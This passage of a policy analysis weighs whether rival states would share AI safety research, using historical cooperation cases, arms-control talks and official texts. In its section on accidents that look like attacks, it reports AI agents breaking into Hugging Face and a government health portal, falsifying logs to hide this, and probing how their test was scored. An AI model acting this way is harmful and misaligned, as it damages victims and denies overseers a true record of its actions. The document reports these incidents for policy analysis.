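The Soviet Union was the largest donor of vaccine to the smallpox eradication campaign while it was also developing the disease as a weapon. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, infecting ten people and killing three. *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) contains an analysis that traces the outbreak to an open-air weapons test on an island in that sea. The first person infected had been working on the deck of a research ship nearby. The commentaries in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies) leave open the possibility that she caught the disease from someone ashore. Either way, helping to fight smallpox did not make the Soviet Union give up the weapon. The campaign's success made such a weapon more dangerous, because people born after countries stopped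 vaccinating had no immunity.

The smallpox campaign also started with a vaccine that Edward Jenner had tested in 1796, so the superpowers only had to produce enough of it and deliver it to everyone who needed it. Hinton's institutes would first have to find a method that works.

### Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. According to Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025), participants attend as individuals and speak mostly off the record, and some can pass what they hear to senior officials at home. A scientist can therefore try out an idea with the other side without committing a government to it.

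At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed placing sealed boxes of seismic instruments on each other's territory to detect underground nuclear tests. British Pugwash (2025) says this meeting and the talks that followed influenced the 1963 test ban treaty. But the treaty still allowed underground tests, so any influence the meeting had did not come from governments adopting its main idea.

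The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles, is a better example. At a conference in India in 1964, the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued that his country should have such defences. American scientists replied that defences would push each side to build more missiles to get through them. Over the following years, Soviet participants came to agree and took the argument to their own officials. The two governments might have limited missile defences anyway, since they were expensive and worked poorly.

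*Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* reports that a literature review by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in both treaties. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) writes in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. Before the 1963 treaty, fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people in many countries. Private talks between AI scientists might likewise achieve little until voters care about the issues being discussed.

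Scientists who took part came under suspicion. The conferences' first patron was Cyrus Eaton, a rich Cleveland industrialist who was openly friendly towards the Soviet Union. In September 1960, he told the press that the next conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The historian Carola Sachse writes that the strongest reaction came from three American members of the committee that ran the conferences, not from Washington. Chinese scientists stopped attending after that year and did not return until the 1980s. In *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, Kraft and Sachse collect studies from several countries of the difficulties participants had in working across the blocs.

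### The space station and ITER

The space station, which Hinton cites as a precedent, fits his proposal poorly. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, after the Soviet collapse, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to other countries. Each partner built and owns its own section. American solar panels supply much of the power, and Russian engines help keep the station at the right height, so neither country can easily run it alone.

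This dependence has held the partnership together better than goodwill could. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the head of its space agency announced that Russia would leave after 2024, but Russia later agreed to stay until 2028, and American and Russian crews kept flying in each other's spacecraft. Dependence was also expensive for the United States, which had no spacecraft of its own to carry astronauts between 2011 and 2020. Russia's price for a seat rose above $80 million in that period. Hinton's institutes would not depend on one another in this way, so a member could leave the network during a political crisis and lose only access to the others' future results.

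The United States has kept China off the International Space Station. A 2011 law bars NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special permission, and China has since built a station of its own. Congress feared that China would learn a lot about missiles from a partnership, because rockets that launch satellites resemble rockets that carry warheads. Russia already had excellent missiles and could learn little about them by taking part. China is also the rival with which the United States would be sharing AI safety research.

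Fusion research in the decades before ITER offers a closer parallel to Hinton's plan. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that they had heated a gas to about 10 million degrees in a ring-shaped magnetic device called a tokamak. Western physicists doubted the figure, so the Soviet team invited British scientists to Moscow, where they measured the temperature with their own laser in 1969 and confirmed it. Western laboratories then built their own tokamaks. To have its result checked, however, the Soviet laboratory had to let foreigners examine its best machine. It could do this because this kind of fusion had no near-term use in weapons and governments had declassified the field ten years earlier.

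The ITER fusion reactor grew out of a proposal that Mikhail Gorbachev made to Ronald Reagan in 1985. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute mostly by making components at home, so that each member's industry learns the technology, and every member may use the results. This division of work is politically attractive but makes the reactor harder to assemble. Bucknall and colleagues give ITER and the International Space Station as examples of rivals sharing costs that no single country wanted to bear. They also note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies may overtake it. A similar delay could make a shared AI safety facility useless.

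### Reports among nuclear operators

A 1975 accident near Leningrad exposed several weaknesses in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, but the Soviet authorities kept the accident largely secret. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, nuclear operators everywhere faced frightened publics, so each had an interest in preventing accidents at the others' plants. In May 1989, 150 organisations that ran plants in 31 countries signed the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow (The Christian Science Monitor, *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents*, 1989).

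WANO took many of its methods from a body that American operators set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Operators report faults and mishaps to their regional centre, which checks that each report is clear and complete and sends it to every member. Teams of foreign engineers also visit plants to review how they are run. Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past* describes membership as voluntary but says that members make a binding commitment to particular standards.

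The exchange can be very fast. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* reports that WANO sent its members a special report six days after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and that every other nuclear plant in the world had replied in detail within two months. WANO needed time to reach that point. According to its *Our History*, its first foreign review took place in Hungary in 1992, and its first special report of this kind followed in 1998.

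The larger problem is that the reviews have focused on how people operate a plant and left out its design and location. Poor design helped cause the Chernobyl disaster, and at Fukushima a tsunami came over a sea wall that was too low and flooded the backup generators. Design and location are harder to discuss because they involve commercial secrets and government decisions. AI institutes could leave a similar gap if they exchange incident rules and test software but not training methods.

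### The cases nobody remembers

People remember these collaborations partly because they lasted or succeeded, which makes cooperation look easier than it is. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and only the smallpox campaign has succeeded. Manela raises a similar objection, that health officials picked the "lowest hanging fruit". Smallpox had no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it developed visible symptoms, and the vaccine worked well. A commenter on the case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* likewise suggests that Pugwash may have become famous for its appealing story rather than its results, but accepts that it probably had some effect.

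The same organisation backed both the smallpox campaign and the malaria programme. The malaria programme had more money but failed, mainly because mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT. Political will was not enough when the target kept changing, as AI systems also do. The successes therefore show that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger, but not how often such cooperation works.

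Most of these collaborations also involved knowledge of little military value. Rocketry is the clear exception, and the United States accepted one rival in that field and excluded the other. The record gives good reason to expect rivals to share AI incident reports, which resemble WANO's, but very little reason to expect them to share training methods with military uses.

### Trust before and after

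Supporters of science diplomacy, the use of scientific contacts to improve relations between states, often claim that collaboration builds trust, but there are few formal evaluations. Ding's study of nuclear safety technology, by contrast, found that sharing anything complex requires trust from the start. The cases here mostly support his finding, at least for governments. Zhdanov made his proposal after Nikita Khrushchev had adopted "peaceful coexistence" with the West, Russia joined the space station when it was friendly with Washington, and WANO began when Gorbachev was opening up Soviet society.

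The people who did the work came to trust each other more afterwards, as Henderson and his Soviet counterparts did, but that trust rarely extended to other subjects. Pugwash has the best claim to have changed relations between states. Gorbachev reportedly told its co-founder Joseph Rotblat that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence, because it is one leader's compliment to an organisation he admired.

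American and Chinese scientists wrote papers on AI safety together for years without drawing their governments into talks. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, and kept this position in the following years. Yet AI did not appear on the agenda of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents until 2023.

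### Three designs for AI

Proposals for international work on AI safety borrow from three kinds of institution. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model for a shared laboratory. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. Its members pay in proportion to their national income, more than a billion Swiss francs a year in total, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Those rules suit particle physics much better than AI. The members have also mostly been friendly states, and CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. An AI laboratory on this model would need enormous computing power and probably a frontier model that every member could study, but Hinton expects states to keep that kind of thing secret. His more ambitious idea, that institutes should make sure the most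 powerful AI systems are benevolent, is closer to this design than his original proposal.

A scientific assessment costs far less and requires the least trust. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change needs only a few million Swiss francs a year because it does no research of its own and the hundreds of scientists who review published studies for it are unpaid. Governments approve its summary line by line. The International AI Safety Report follows a similar approach, but without this form of government approval. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) praises such efforts for making discussion less political, but warns that politicians can reframe expert findings for their own purposes and that some scientists have political biases too. An assessment could help persuade governments that the danger is real, but it cannot reveal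 what companies have learned and not published, and it does not produce new methods.

Hinton's main proposal is a network of national institutes that exchange results. Each state pays for its own institute, and two states are enough to begin. Members must either trust the results they receive or be able to check them. The smallpox campaign relied on outside laboratories to check vaccine quality. When WHO surveyed the world's smallpox vaccine in 1967, two reference laboratories found that much of the vaccine made in developing countries, and some made in industrialised ones, fell below international standards.

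Testing a rival's training method at home would serve the same purpose, but it would not reveal a failure that the rival had kept secret. WANO addresses this problem by sending foreign engineers into the plants. For AI, that would mean letting a rival's researchers look closely at how a country tests and runs its best systems. Hinton designed his network to avoid giving that access.

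## The record of talks on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and misinformation

Hinton named cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons and fake videos as uses of AI on which states are unlikely to cooperate. Governments have negotiated over hacking and autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and over propaganda since the 1930s. The results mostly support his view, but governments have agreed to more than it suggests, and one agreement may have changed a rival's behavior, at least for a few years.

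### Hacking and the UN norms

Hacking lets a government read a rival's military plans, copy its companies' designs or hide inside its power grid in case of war. It costs little, and the victim often cannot prove who did it. AI makes hacking easier still. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in a Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, notes that AI lowers the barrier for criminal hackers.

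In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure, such as power stations and hospitals. They should not attack the emergency teams that repair hacked systems, or knowingly let others use their territory for illegal attacks. The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and Russia denied involvement.

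Governments still reaffirm the norms against cyberattacks, and in 2025 the UN's members agreed to set up a permanent forum on cybersecurity. But nobody has the authority to rule that a state has broken a norm, and the wording is open to interpretation. In 2024 American agencies said that hackers working for China had hidden in American energy, water and transport systems so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the accusation is true, hidden access does no damage until someone uses it, so a state could keep it without clearly violating the norm against damaging critical infrastructure.

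### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrow promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks on it twice a year and set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

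The pledge covered only theft for commercial gain, and Dark Reading's *China, US Agree To Not Conduct Cyberespionage For Economic Gain* (2015) notes that it left out traditional espionage. A government that copied the design of an aircraft engine to help its own manufacturer would break the pledge, but it could copy the same design to learn how to shoot the aircraft down. The Americans wanted this exception as much as the Chinese did. Earlier that year, hackers had stolen the personnel files of millions of federal employees, and American officials suspected China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* reports that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he "kind of" saluted the Chinese for it.

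The United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies anyway, so the pledge required almost no change from it. China was giving up something useful, and did so under pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that, in the weeks before Xi's visit, press leaks suggested Washington was considering sanctions on Chinese people and companies that profited from stolen data.

The best public evidence on whether China kept its word comes from the cybersecurity company FireEye. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers the activity, from early 2013 to June 2016, of 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of operating in China or serving Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 break-ins to computer networks, as The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016) reported. The legal site Lawfare read FireEye's monthly chart as showing a fall from 60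 or 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 to fewer than ten from the autumn of 2015.

The timing makes it hard to credit the pledge with all of this, because the fall began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye suspected three causes:

- Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. Some hackers had probably been stealing for companies on the side, and the reforms would have reduced that whatever Washington did.
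- A series of public reports in early 2013 had exposed Chinese operations, including those of a military unit that stole from companies.
- The United States had begun to retaliate. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese officers, the first time that it had prosecuted foreign government personnel for commercial hacking.

According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, some members of the Obama administration preferred the last explanation. The charges came just before the decline, but so did several of Xi's reforms. FireEye found no coordinated change among the groups that remained active, though one might have expected one if Beijing had ordered them all to stop. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

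FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly at its own customers. It thought the Chinese approach was becoming more refined, and more careful hackers leave fewer traces. Part of the recorded fall may therefore have occurred because FireEye detected a smaller share of break-ins.

Whatever caused the improvement, it did not last. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing from companies in at least a dozen countries while working with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said that China had broken the 2015 pledge, which China denied. By then the two countries were fighting a trade war, so China had less reason to keep a promise it had made partly to avoid economic penalties.

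The pledge spread widely, but its results were much more limited. Two months later, the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, adopted nearly the same words (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). They could agree so quickly because they had a precise definition to copy and because the text left every government free to spy for its own security.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Armies want these weapons because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams radio signals, and because one person can launch many of them.

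States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. A group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block a result. Palayer and Bruun report that by the end of 2024 the group still had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Most members were content with a working description, but Russia and Türkiye wanted a definition before they would discuss rules. Others argued over whether the definition should include the word "lethal", since a weapon can be autonomous and destroy only equipment.

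The details of the disagreement partly support Hinton, because governments came closest to agreement on weapons that would endanger their own users. Most states, with Russia the main exception, accepted that the law already rules out weapons whose behaviour nobody can reasonably predict or control. They split over limits on weapons that work as intended. New Zealand and Pakistan, among others, wanted to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians and to targets that are objects. Germany, Israel and Britain opposed such fixed limits, and the United States rejected the claim that a weapon is unlawful if nobody can explain its decisions afterwards.

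China has gone furthest in separating the two kinds. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it proposed banning weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little. It would also leave almost everything armies are developing untouched.

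In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements for a set of rules but did not settle whether the rules would be binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The treaty's members met in Geneva in November for a review conference, held every five years. Before it opened, Human Rights Watch complained in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that some states had for years used the consensus rule to obstruct progress, and called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

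Campaigners against autonomous weapons won two more years of talks, but no promise that the result would be binding. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 of the 128 members wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel led the opposition. Russia's procedural objections forced the chair to cancel several meetings, and negotiators reached a compromise after four in the morning on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts will now draft an instrument and recommend its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) she accepted that one could also see the glass as half empty.

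The same proposals pass easily at the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority and are not binding. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the first vote, held in 2023 in the committee that handles disarmament. The next year's resolution arranged informal talks in New York, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots expressed disappointment that the third resolution still did not call for negotiations to begin. The fourth resolution, in October 2026, did call for them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

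| Committee vote | Main request | For | Against | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | For |
| 2024 | Informal talks | 161 | 3 | For |
| 2025 | Agreed elements for an instrument | 156 | 5 | Against |
| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | Against |

Support stayed about the same as the request grew stronger, but the United States changed sides after Donald Trump returned to office. In 2026 it voted against the resolution with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China has been more cautious, and was one of seven countries that abstained when the full Assembly voted on the 2025 text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

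Even promises with no legal force have lost support. The Netherlands began a series of summits on military AI in The Hague in 2023, where more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 63 countries adopted a longer list of actions, but China, India and Israel did not, and the hosts had not invited Russia. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present initially signed the declaration (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including Britain, France, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine.

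According to a commentary by RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, this was the first of the three documents that neither the United States nor China signed. Governments felt caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" over restrictions on military AI, according to a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because a non-binding declaration puts its signatories at little disadvantage. The same report says that tensions between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign anything together.

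### Misinformation

Governments disagree about what harm misinformation does, whereas those negotiating over weapons at least agree that physical injury is a harm. Western officials usually define misinformation by whether a message is true. They call false content misinformation, and disinformation if somebody spreads it in order to deceive. Russia and China are more concerned with how a message affects a state's stability. In 2011, together with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, they proposed a code of conduct under which states would help curb information that incites separatism or undermines another country's political and social order. That definition could cover an accurate report of a massacre but would exclude a false story that flattered the government. The United States and its allies saw the code as an excuse for censorship.

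The US government funds Voice of America, which publishes in Mandarin. Washington regards this as providing news to people without a free press, while Beijing regards the broadcasts as interference and has jammed them. An agreement against foreign manipulation would have to specify whether such broadcasts are covered, and neither government would let the other decide.

Both countries have also used the methods they condemn. In 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had used fake accounts during the Covid-19 pandemic to turn Filipinos against a Chinese vaccine when it was the main one available to them. American companies and researchers have exposed large networks of fake accounts that praise China and attack its critics. Such campaigns are cheap, and a government can run them through contractors and deny involvement. AI makes them cheaper by producing convincing text, voices and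 video in any language.

Allies have disagreed about misinformation too. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described an online campaign, possibly with Russian backing, for the candidate who came first. Two months later the American vice president, J. D. Vance, told the Munich Security Conference that cancelling the election was a worse threat to democracy than the campaign. If the United States and a NATO ally cannot agree on whether the campaign or the annulment did the harm, the United States and China have little chance of agreeing on such questions.

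In 1936, states signed a League of Nations convention requiring them to stop radio broadcasts that incited unrest abroad or contained false statements likely to damage international understanding. Germany, Italy and Japan, whose propaganda the others had most reason to fear, never joined. In 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on countering disinformation without a vote, but the Secretary-General reported the following year that the word had no universally accepted definition. The lack of a definition had made it easy for governments to oppose disinformation together, since each could decide for itself what the word meant.

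National laws have a small technical overlap. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar requirement. These rules may help people recognise an advertiser's fake video, but an intelligence agency would leave the label off.

### What makes agreement difficult

Agreement is difficult because governments want to keep a practice that gives them an advantage, they can often deny using it, their rivals can't easily check, and they define the harm differently. The advantage seems to matter most. The 2015 pledge is a useful test because the negotiators had partly overcome each obstacle. The definition was narrow, private investigators had made denial less convincing and could roughly count the break-ins, and the threat of sanctions had made theft less profitable. Once that threat lost its force, the theft continued, even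 though the definition was just as clear and the investigators were just as capable.

Deniability can undermine even the parts of an agreement that seem to work. In December 2015, at the first ministerial meeting on cybercrime created by the pledge, Chinese officials said they had arrested the hackers who stole the US federal personnel files, and called the theft an ordinary crime. That may have been true, but American officials had reason to doubt it, and a government that employs hackers informally can always make a few arrests to appear to comply.

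Compliance is hardest to verify for autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software, so an inspector would not know how a drone would choose its targets after the inspection. After a strike, the wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved the target. Anews notes that public information about attacks does not always establish how much people were involved.

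States often use disputes over definitions as an excuse to avoid agreement. Russia, which wants no rules on autonomous weapons, has delayed them by insisting on defining the weapons first. But the dispute over information is real, because an authoritarian government that accepted the Western definition would have to tolerate truthful criticism from abroad.

Sharing safety research avoids most of these obstacles, although a government that counts disobedience to the ruling party as a loss of control would want different research from one that does not.

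### Limits that rivals accept

Rival states have nonetheless banned some weapons that they could use against an enemy. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States and China had both been developing such lasers, and they joined the ban. Neither country gave up much, because blinding soldiers would have horrified the public without deciding many battles.

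Bans can also weaken when a weapon becomes more useful. In 2025 the General Assembly backed the treaty against anti-personnel mines by 159 votes to 1, while several of the treaty's members, including Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, were preparing to leave it. Those countries all border Russia or its ally Belarus and had come to think they might need mines. Nearly every country has joined the ban on chemical weapons, but the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* records a 2024 resolution that condemned their use since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain. Russia and China voted against the resolution. A resolution on strengthening the ban on biological weapons passed the same day without a vote, which fits Hinton's view of viruses, although a state's public support can mean little, as the Soviet Union's secret programme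 showed.

A government may also accept a limit but refuse to let others impose it. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said that people would stay in control of decisions to use their nuclear weapons. In December 2025, all three and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems.

Cooperation against criminals is easier still, because a gang that steals from hospitals usually serves no government's purposes. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a gang that locked companies' files for ransom, and said it was acting on an American request. Six weeks later it invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation ended. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a convention against cybercrime that Russia had first proposed. Dozens of countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and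 Britain but not the United States. Governments define crime differently, and human rights groups fear they will use the convention to pursue critics who have fled abroad.

Hinton's division between harms that unite states and harms that divide them is therefore one of degree. The gain a state expects from a practice predicts its behaviour better than the kind of harm does. Rivals will limit a weapon they can aim if it is not very useful, and will secretly build one that could spread to their own people if they think it might win a war.

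### When an accident looks like an attack

Some events fit both of Hinton's categories. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By Hinton's reasoning, states should want to work together to prevent such events, because the agents were acting outside their developer's control. But to the victim they were cyberattacks, on which he expects states to work against each other.

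Both victims had good relations with the United States and little reason to suspect that the US government had ordered the break-in. Suppose instead that an American company's AI agent had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers and shut them down. China's investigators would look for the evidence that usually identifies a hacker, such as familiar tools, reused servers, working hours and the choice of target. But an AI agent can write new tools, work around the clock and run on rented machines anywhere. Even if the investigators traced the agent to the company, they would not know whether anybody had sent it.

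The evidence of intent would be in the United States, in the instructions people gave the agent and the record of what it did next. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. It could say so because it had evidence from the agents' reasoning and messages. The United States would be reluctant to give China such records because they would reveal much about the model and how its developer tests it. If the agents had falsified some of the logs, China might not believe the rest.

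Whoever orders a cyberattack can also lose control of it partway through. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. It demanded a ransom, as criminal software does, but paying did not restore the files. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility. The victims included Russian companies, among them the state oil company Rosneft, so the attackers probably did not mean it to spread so far. An AI agent on a spying mission could likewise exceed its orders, and the government that sent it could then truthfully call the damage an accident without admitting to the mission.

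The UN norms are little help when a company loses control of an AI agent. Under these norms, a state should not intentionally damage infrastructure or knowingly let others misuse its territory. The company's government would not have intended any damage and may not have known about the loss of control.

The victim also learns nothing when the other government says that a break-in was an accident, because an attacker would say the same. A statement is useful only if an honest government is more likely to make it than a dishonest one. An early warning is therefore better evidence than a late denial. As an invented example, suppose the victim initially thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a break-in is an accident, and that a government would warn the victim before the victim noticed anything in 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of attacks. A warning then raises the probability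 of an accident to 80 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 12 percent. This is why an incident channel like the one that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could help, and why an accident that nobody reports in time would look more like an attack.

The developer must notice the accident before anyone can give that warning. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

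## Whether governments believe the danger is shared

Rivals will share safety research only if their governments believe that losing control of AI threatens them all, and believe it strongly enough to give something up. Official texts show the positions governments choose to take, and surveys show what researchers or citizens say when asked. Neither shows what a government would give up, because a ministry can warn of runaway AI without committing to anything, and voters who tell a pollster that AI should slow down may still vote on other issues, such as petrol prices.

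### China's official texts

Most of the 13 points in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs deal with development: data, computing power, energy, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The plan does not use the phrase "loss of control", though it lists "controllability" among its aims. Point 10 comes fairly close to Hinton's proposal. In it, China calls for more spending on safety research, sharing information about AI risks, and open platforms for exchanging best practices. But the plan was issued in the name of the Shanghai conference, not the central government, and Concordia AI found no government body assigned to carry it out. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang argued that people should always control AI.

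China has been more explicit in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it writes mainly for its own industry. TC260, a national standards committee that the country's internet regulator oversees, has issued a new version every September since 2024. In the 2025 version, the committee said it could not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". Jiang (2025) quotes the full scenario in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

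A year later, the drafters wrote in the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should be alert to the possibility of losing control over its speed and direction. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, but the same chapter calls innovation and development the first priority.

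The framework is guidance rather than law, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in a state television interview that regulators can still measure companies against it (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). It has also led to firmer rules. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) note that TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed only four months after the framework's first version. They add that control over political content, rather than fear of runaway AI, has driven most of China's binding AI rules.

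A Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), describes a policy that three Chinese agencies issued in May 2026. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. These measures are better evidence than a premier's speech that the government believes in the danger, because Chinese companies will have to pay for them. But officials who thought an AI takeover was fanciful might have written much the same rules, since an agent that deletes a customer's files is bad for business.

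### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. When Chinese AI companies published a set of pledges in 2025, they used the word once in the Chinese title and "security and safety" in the English title, as IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) shows. Officials also use it in compounds such as "political security", which means above all the security of Communist Party rule. A Chinese call for AI *anquan* can therefore refer to AI that escapes human control, to hackers, or to a chatbot that repeats banned opinions.

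Chinese statements about AI safety often refer to several dangers at once. Jiang quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as saying that the 2025 framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the current version also covers threats to the state's ideology and classes the loss of supplies through other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI.

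The double meaning of "safety" could cause practical trouble for a network of institutes. Much the same kind of training teaches a model not to seek power and not to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. An American institute that shared an improved technique might also improve Chinese censorship, and members of Congress would certainly ask about it.

The ambiguity does not show bad faith, though. The German word *Sicherheit* has the same two meanings, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to stress crime and national security. The two senses also overlap for the Chinese leadership, which helps Hinton's argument. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. The party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has a strong reason to fear such an AI.

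### The United States

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, but it includes research on interpretability and on ways of controlling AI systems, led by the Defense Department's research agency. The stated reason is that armed forces and intelligence agencies cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. The plan also provides for testing frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

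Hinton's institutes would want to exchange much of the research that this plan supports. But the plan presents control over AI as a way to make American AI more useful for defence, and a government that sees control this way has a reason not to share its methods.

American officials have also been hostile to international institutions for AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That position does not rule out exchanges between two governments, and the administration agreed to an incident channel with China that September. OhmyNews reports that Congress was meanwhile discussing outside audits of developers, off switches and a ban on developing superintelligence.

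A joint declaration binds a government only as long as the government wants it to. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Fifteen months later, under a new US administration, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety.

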